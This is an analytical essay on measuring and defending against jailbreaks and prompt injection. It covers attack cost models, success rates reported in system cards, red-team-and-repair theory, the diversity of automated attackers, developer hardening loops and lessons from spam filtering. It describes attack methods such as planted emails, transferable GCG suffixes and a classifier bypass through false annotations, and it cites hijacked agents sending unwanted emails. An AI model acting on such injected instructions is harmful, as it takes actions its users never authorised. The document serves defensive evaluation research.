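### An attack found once and used by thousands

Let F be the cost of finding an attack, n the number of times people use it, c the cost of each use, and s the share of uses that succeed. The cost per success is then

(F/n + c) / s.

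Suppose someone rents eight graphics cards for a day at $2 an hour each, so F is $384. The prompt they find works half the time on new requests, and each use costs 2 cents. The average cost per success is about $77 after 10 uses, 81 cents after 1,000, and 5 cents after 100,000, when the search accounts for less than 1 cent of it.

If the defender doubles the cost of the search, the cost per success rises from 81 cents to $1.58 at 1,000 uses, but by less than a cent at 100,000 uses. Halving s would double the cost per success no matter how many people share the prompt.

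For a prompt injection, even c can be close to zero, because many agents may read the same planted text. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, which describes the company's tests of the model, gives the example of one email sent to a thousand inboxes.

Nasr and colleagues' standard is the better one for attacks like these. Once one person has spent the day of computing, anyone can use the attack, including people who could never have found it. It also doesn't matter whether the search was financially worthwhile for that person, since he may have done it for a reward or for reputation. The cost-based view works better when each new request needs a new search, because then n stays at 1 and the attacker pays the full $384 every time.

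Password systems deal with the same problem by adding different random data to each user's password before hashing it. A thief then has to attack each password separately instead of preparing one table for all of them. A model provider could try to vary its defence between customers, but an attack that transfers between different companies' models would probably also transfer between two versions of the same defence.

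An evaluator should therefore report the resources needed to find an attack separately from those needed to reuse it, and test whether the attack works on requests it wasn't made for. In one of Ehghaghi and colleagues' experiments, GCG suffixes made on the 0.5B Qwen2.5 model worked on 15% of requests to the 8B Qwen3 model. (Elsewhere, the paper gives the source model as a version of Tulu 3.) A single figure for ten attempts would not show that the success rate rose quickly and then levelled off, which gave the attacker little reason to put more resources into the small model.

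### Prompt injection figures in system cards

Some developers already publish parts of such a curve. The figures in this table come from Anthropic's system cards for models before Fable 5.2, as reported by VentureBeat, Digital Applied (2026) and The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

| Model | Task | Conditions | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | Using a computer through its screen | 1 attempt, no safeguards | 17.8% |
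| Opus 4.6 | Same | 200 attempts, no safeguards | 78.6% |
| Opus 4.6 | Same | 200 attempts, with safeguards | 57.1% |
| Opus 4.6 | Coding | 200 attempts, no safeguards | 0% |
| Opus 4.8 | Coding | Adaptive attack, 200 attempts per scenario | 2.09% |
| Fable 5 | Coding | Same | 0.41% |
| Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan benchmark | 15 attempts | 5.5% |
| Opus 5 | Gray Swan benchmark | 15 attempts | 2.0% |

The attack success rate for Opus 4.6 is 0%, 17.8%, 57.1% or 78.6%, depending on the task, the number of attempts and the safeguards, so a single number is not enough to describe the model's robustness. The two computer-use results for 200 attempts differ only in the safeguards, which lowered the success rate by about a quarter, from 78.6% to 57.1%. These percentages match 11 and 8 scenarios out of 14, so the test may have been small.

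An evaluator also has to measure the curve instead of calculating it from the first attempt. If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, the attacker would reach a 79% success rate after eight attempts. The actual rate was only 78.6% after 200. Some scenarios were presumably easy to break and others very hard, so most of the later attempts went into the hard ones.

Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 faced the same number of attempts on coding tasks, so the fall from 2.09% to 0.41% is probably a real improvement. The meaning of 0.41% for a user depends on what the evaluators counted. If it is the share of all attempts that succeeded, and every attempt had the same chance, at least one of the 200 attempts would succeed in 56% of scenarios. But the share would also be 0.41% if 41% of attempts succeeded in one scenario out of a hundred and none succeeded in the other 99. Developers can remove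 the ambiguity by reporting the share of scenarios broken after 1, 10, 100 and 200 attempts.

Fable 5's 0.41% and Opus 4.6's 57.1% come from different tasks and may not count the same thing, so they don't show that the newer model is more than a hundred times safer. On coding, Opus 4.6's figure was 0%.

The Gray Swan benchmark allows comparisons between companies, with some caution. Gray Swan, the firm behind the competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe, built it from 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks that people submitted to its competitions. It chose attacks that worked against several models, so the set is strong, but it is also static. Anthropic notes that models used in the competitions tend to do worse, because people tailored many of the attacks to them. This gives a newer model that wasn't used an advantage over an older one that was, which may explain some of the difference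 between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

Safeguards differ between companies too. Gray Swan tested the Claude models without their special protection against prompt injection but with Anthropic's standard classifiers on. When these classifiers block a request to Fable 5.1, the older Opus 4.8 can answer instead, so the result can reflect both models. Anthropic understands that Gray Swan tested other companies' models through their public services, which may include extra safeguards. The benchmark doesn't measure two further safeguards in Anthropic's own products, one that inspects what the agent reads and one that can block what it does.

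A measured success rate of zero also requires careful interpretation. According to The Decoder, no attack on Opus 5 as a browser agent succeeded in any of 129 scenarios. If these were a random sample of what users face, that attacker's true success rate could still be as high as 2.3%, at 95% confidence. A stronger attacker could succeed more often, as Kurakin and colleagues found with Gemini 4 Argon.

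OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as "significantly more robust to prompt injections" than GPT-5.6 Sol. That helps customers decide whether to upgrade, but it doesn't let them compare either model with Claude. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* claims to be the only known benchmark with any successful attacks on Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. PromptArmor, a security company, has a commercial interest in finding failures. Still, if even one of its attacks is genuine, other benchmarks recorded zeros because their attacks were limited, not because the model is immune.

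## Testing and repairing repeatedly after release

A success rate or an attack cost describes one version of a model against the attackers of the time. It goes out of date when the developer retrains the model or attackers get better tools, so developers repeatedly test the model and repair what they find. Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, ask when this process protects a system and how much a defender should spend on it. Their guarantee is strong, but evidence from real testing only partly supports its assumptions.

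### When repeated repair covers every attack

Suppose the number of possible attacks is finite and testing proceeds in rounds. Majumdar and Chavan make three assumptions:

- In every round, testers have at least a probability ε of finding any given attack that still works.
- The defender repairs whatever they find before the next round.
- Repairs last, so no later update lets an old attack work again.

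A given attack then survives t rounds with probability at most (1 − ε)^t. If there are N attacks, the probability that at least one still works is at most N(1 − ε)^t. To bring this down to δ, it is enough to run

t = ln(N/δ) / ε

rounds. With 10,000 attacks, a 1% chance per round and 95% confidence, t is ln(10,000/0.05)/0.01, or about 1,221 rounds. At one round a day, that takes three years and four months.

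The number of rounds depends more on how hard each attack is to find than on how many attacks there are. Increasing the number of attacks from 10,000 to a million would raise the number of rounds from 1,221 to 1,682, while halving the chance of finding each attack would double it.

Testers can reduce their effort over time, but not too quickly. If their chance of finding an attack is 1/2 in the first round, 1/3 in the second, 1/4 in the third and so on, they will eventually find it. If the chances are instead 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, there is an even chance that they never will.

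The theorem has no term for harmless requests. A filter that blocks everything covers all 10,000 attacks in the first round.

### New attacks and families of attacks

The list of attacks may also keep growing. A model that accepts longer conversations is open to attacks that didn't fit before, such as filling the prompt with hundreds of examples of a compliant assistant. Majumdar and Chavan prove that the defender will still eventually cover each attack. But she may never have covered all of them at once.

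Suppose 10,000 attacks work today, testers have a 1% chance of finding and fixing each one per round, and 100 new ones become possible every round. Testers fix about 100 per round, so the number of working attacks stays at about 10,000. Each attack lasts only 100 rounds on average, but an attacker needs just one that works now. In practice, the number of possible attacks could grow much faster, because with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, allowing one more token multiplies the number of possible texts by 100,000.

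Testing and repair take fewer rounds if one repair covers a whole family of related attacks. Suppose the original 10,000 attacks fall into 100 families of 100. If testers have an independent 1% chance of finding each member, they find at least one member of a given family 63% of the time. The same formula, with 100 families instead of 10,000 attacks, gives 12 rounds instead of 1,221. If only half of the repairs cover the whole family, it gives 24 rounds. A family that testers rarely find still takes a long time to repair.

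*AutoPI* (2026), which describes an automated attacker, gives some support to this picture. It reports that working prompt injections lie in regions, one for each technique, and that these regions overlap where attackers combine techniques.

### Making attacks unprofitable

A defender who can't prevent every attack may still be able to make searching for one a waste of the attacker's effort. Majumdar and Chavan model this as a Stackelberg game. The defender moves first, investing in a discovery rate m, which determines how quickly she finds a vulnerability herself, and a repair rate u. If the attacker finds the vulnerability first, he can exploit it for an average time of 1/u before she repairs it.

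He sees both rates and chooses a search effort a, which costs him c per unit. His search productivity is r, so he finds vulnerabilities at the rate ra and wins the race with probability ra/(ra + m). If he gains v per unit of time while the exploit works, his expected payoff is

(v/u) × ra/(ra + m) − ca.

His best effort is zero when m × u is at least vr/c. Below that threshold, the probability of compromise is 1 minus the square root of mu/(vr/c). If the threshold is 1, three defenders would get these results:

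| Discovery rate, m | Repair rate, u | Probability of compromise | Expected time compromised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1 | 50% | 0.50 |
| 0.25 | 2 | 29% | 0.15 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Repairing flaws twice as fast makes a successful attack less likely, even though repair begins only after an attack has succeeded. The attacker expects to keep his access for half as long, so he puts less effort into searching for a flaw.

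Better discovery can instead increase his effort. With u and r both at 1, raising m from 0.04 to 0.25 raises his effort from 0.16 to 0.25, because he now has a stronger competitor in the race. The probability of compromise still falls, from 80% to 50%. An increase in attempts after a defender improves her testing therefore doesn't necessarily mean that her defence has got worse.

Deterrence can also lapse when the defender changes nothing. If a better attacking model doubles r, the threshold rises to 2, and the defender in the last row faces a 29% chance of compromise. Attackers' tools do improve this much. Kurakin and colleagues attacked seven models with a limit of 150 queries per scenario. On average, the models resisted in 42.1% of scenarios when the attacker was Gemini 3.6 Flash and in 23.1% when it was Gemini 4 Argon.

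Deterrence may also cost more than it saves. Suppose the defender in the first row loses 10 per unit of time compromised, and extra discovery costs her 8 per unit:

| Choice | Discovery rate | Cost of extra discovery | Expected loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy nothing | 0.25 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Buy some | 0.39 | 1.13 | 3.75 | 4.88 |
| Deter him | 1 | 6 | 0 | 6 |

The provider's best choice is to buy a little discovery and accept a 37.5% chance of compromise, because each further unit prevents less harm than the one before. If discovery cost 5 or less per unit, her best choice would be deterrence, and if it cost more than 10, it would be to buy none. These thresholds depend on whose losses she counts. A provider who bears only a tenth of her users' losses would buy nothing once the price reached 1.

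When the cost of repair falls, it can make sense for a defender to invest in more repair and less discovery. In one of Majumdar and Chavan's numerical experiments, letting the defender invest in repair cut the expected time compromised from 0.58 to 0.25 but left the probability of compromise at 58%. An evaluator who reported only the attack success rate would miss that improvement.

The numbers in these experiments are illustrative. The game also assumes that the attacker's gain builds up over time. This fits a jailbreak that people share and use until the developer blocks it, but not a prompt injection that triggers a single bank transfer, because the thief has the money before any repair begins. Only better discovery of vulnerabilities or limits on what the agent may do would help against such an attack.

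### Testers who keep finding the same attack

The coverage theorem holds only if testers have some chance of finding every attack that still works. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that automated attackers can appear very productive and still fall well short of this condition.

PISmith and RL-Hammer are two programs that use reinforcement learning to train a model to write prompt injections. Each program attacked Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on 560 pairs of a user's task and an attacker's goal. PISmith succeeded on 68.75% of the pairs and collected 7,132 successful injections. RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39% and collected 4,282.

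The researchers then trained separate copies of the model on the two collections. They tested each copy on 40 pairs from AgentDojo, using three attacks that had played no part in the training. Two of these attacks kept rewriting their injections for up to about 250 attempts. The researchers repeated the comparison with a Llama model and with a second training method, in which the model imitates correct behaviour. They also tried a new attacker of their own, PIPETTE-Red. The table gives the success rate of whichever of the three attacks did best:

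| Model and training method | Trained on RL-Hammer's attacks | Trained on PISmith's | Trained on PIPETTE-Red's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 27.5% | 47.5% | 20.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, imitation | 15.0% | 12.5% | 2.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reinforcement learning | 25.0% | 27.5% | 10.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, imitation | 15.0% | 20.0% | 5.0% |

PISmith's larger collection produced the agent that was easier to hijack in three of the four comparisons. This result rests mainly on the first row, with 19 hijacked pairs against 11. In the other rows, the two agents differ by only one or two pairs out of 40, and the two Llama collections were almost the same size (1,783 and 1,671 injections). Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, adds that the researchers picked these 40 pairs because simple attacks had already worked on them, so the rates are higher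 than they would be on ordinary tasks. Both agents were trained, so the comparison doesn't show that training made either one worse than an untrained agent.

The evidence that the programs repeated themselves is better. He and colleagues had a language model explain how each successful injection redirected the agent, and grouped the explanations into recurring techniques. Another model then rated how fully those techniques accounted for injections from an attack the programs had not seen, with scores rescaled to run from 0 to 1. On Qwen, RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.20, and PISmith's stagnated or fell after the early rounds. Both programs have measures to encourage variety, but these are based on wording. RL-Hammer's developers reported that it satisfied their measures by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text.

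PIPETTE-Red earns an extra reward when a successful injection uses a technique that is not yet in its collection. Its score reached about 0.60 on Qwen. Its collection of 8,299 injections was also the largest of the three and gave the most robust agents in every row. A large collection therefore does no harm in itself, but thousands of versions of one trick add little. Developers who report how many attacks they have found should also report how many techniques those attacks use.

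*GPT-Red* describes a similar collapse at OpenAI. In early self-play runs with a single defender, attackers often settled on a narrow class of attacks. Training against many defenders with different weaknesses reduced the problem.

Weak testers can leave the same gap. The weaker attackers in Kurakin and colleagues' tests never broke Gemini 4 Argon within 150 queries, so they would have given a developer nothing to repair. The final system from He and colleagues, which also trains the agent to check that each action serves the user's request, held the success rate of adaptive attacks to between 0% and 10% on three models. Their attacker was a model with only 4 billion weights, so a stronger one might do better.

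### How developers find and repair attacks

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a "rapid response loop" for its browser agent. An automated attacker found a new class of injections, including one that made the agent send the user's resignation to his chief executive. OpenAI trained a new version of the agent against these attacks, strengthened the safeguards around it and released the update to all users. The company still considers prompt injection "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

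OpenAI hopes that letting its own attacker read the agent's private reasoning will help it stay ahead of outsiders. Kurakin and colleagues' results suggest the advantage is real but modest. With Gemini 3.8 Flash as both attacker and defender, the defender resisted in 73% of scenarios when its reasoning was hidden and in 61% when the attacker could read it.

*Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) describes how Google finds attacks through human testers, automated attackers, rewards for outside researchers and published attacks. Staff reproduce each finding, check whether it duplicates an earlier one and file it by technique. They then generate variants to train and test the defences, aiming to defend against a whole family of attacks instead of just one. For urgent cases, they can change a setting or block a particular pattern faster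 than they can retrain a model. Such a fix raises the repair rate, but an attacker may be able to get round it by rewording the injection.

Outside testers are useful because their blind spots differ from the developer's. Anthropic reports in *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* that government testers found vulnerabilities before and after release. For example, false annotations let an attack bypass a classifier completely until Anthropic patched the vulnerability. Reports of real incidents also help testers find attacks, but only after someone has been harmed.

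None of these accounts gives a failure rate for repairs. *GPT-Red* gives the best indication of how far repairs carry over to related attacks. OpenAI has used successive versions of this attacker to train every main model since GPT-5.2. GPT-5.1 resisted attacks that imitate the model's own reasoning in 5.2% of cases, and GPT-5.6 resisted them in 95.9%. GPT-5.6's robustness ranged from just over 50% to 89% on stronger attacks and types of task that OpenAI had kept out of its training. Repairs clearly help against related attacks, but they don't stop every attack in a family, although the 12-round calculation assumes they do.

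### Whether repairs last

A newer model can be less robust than an older one. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) tried two kinds of jailbreak on three Claude models. Attempts succeeded 2.72% of the time against Fable 5, 5.76% against Opus 4.8, and 8.19% against Fable 5.1, the newest of the three. One of the two attacks adapts to its target, so the models faced different prompts. The study therefore can't show that a particular repair stopped working, but a customer who upgraded from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 would have had a model that was easier to jailbreak.

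A developer has to rerun old attacks to test whether repairs last. OpenAI did this with the human-written injections from a 2025 competition, and none of them worked on GPT-5.6. This suggests that the repairs have lasted, but it is little evidence of how well the model would resist new attacks.

Majumdar and Chavan recommend keeping every confirmed attack, together with a set of harmless requests, and rejecting any update that lets one of the attacks through or blocks one of the requests. This is a good use for a static attack set. It can require many tests, however, because an attack may fail once and succeed the next time. To be 95% confident that an attack succeeds less than 1% of the time, a developer needs to see it fail 299 times in a row. For 10,000 old attacks, that means about 3 million tests per update.

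### The record of spam filtering

Spam filters have gone through this process for about thirty years. *Agentic AI* (2026) describes how administrators in the mid-1990s responded to bulk email with keyword filters and simple rules. Spammers then broke up the keywords with punctuation and meaningless formatting tags. As *"In vivo" spam filtering* explains, some filters responded by removing these additions before analyzing the email and counting them as further evidence of spam. This repair worked for every word disguised in this way.

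Spammers moved on to other methods, such as putting the message in an image and sending it from hijacked computers (*Machine Learning for E-mail Spam Filtering*, 2016). A filter that reads only words can't detect either, so these methods enlarged the set of possible attacks, much as longer contexts do for language models.

Early filters did not make spam unprofitable. *Spam filter analysis* puts spam at 40% of all email at the end of 2002 and more than 50% by June 2003. Sending another email cost almost nothing, so the threshold for deterrence in Majumdar and Chavan's game would have been very high.

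*Leveraging Sociological Models for Predictive Analytics* (2012) found that, over 30 months, the features of spam moved almost steadily towards those of legitimate email. In the 2004 game, by contrast, the players went back and forth between the same words. This may be because the simulated filter learned only from the latest round, whereas real filters usually learn from a longer history. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) provides a dated collection of jailbreaks, so developers can test a detector on attacks that appeared after its training and see how quickly it needs retraining.

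Some later defences against spam didn't depend on recognising its content. DMARC, a 2012 standard, lets the owner of an internet domain tell email providers what to do with messages that fail checks on who sent them. Rewording a message doesn't help a spammer pass those checks, just as rewording an injection doesn't help an attacker if the agent can't send money. *Agentic AI* notes the drawback that DMARC gave large email providers more control over whose mail arrives.
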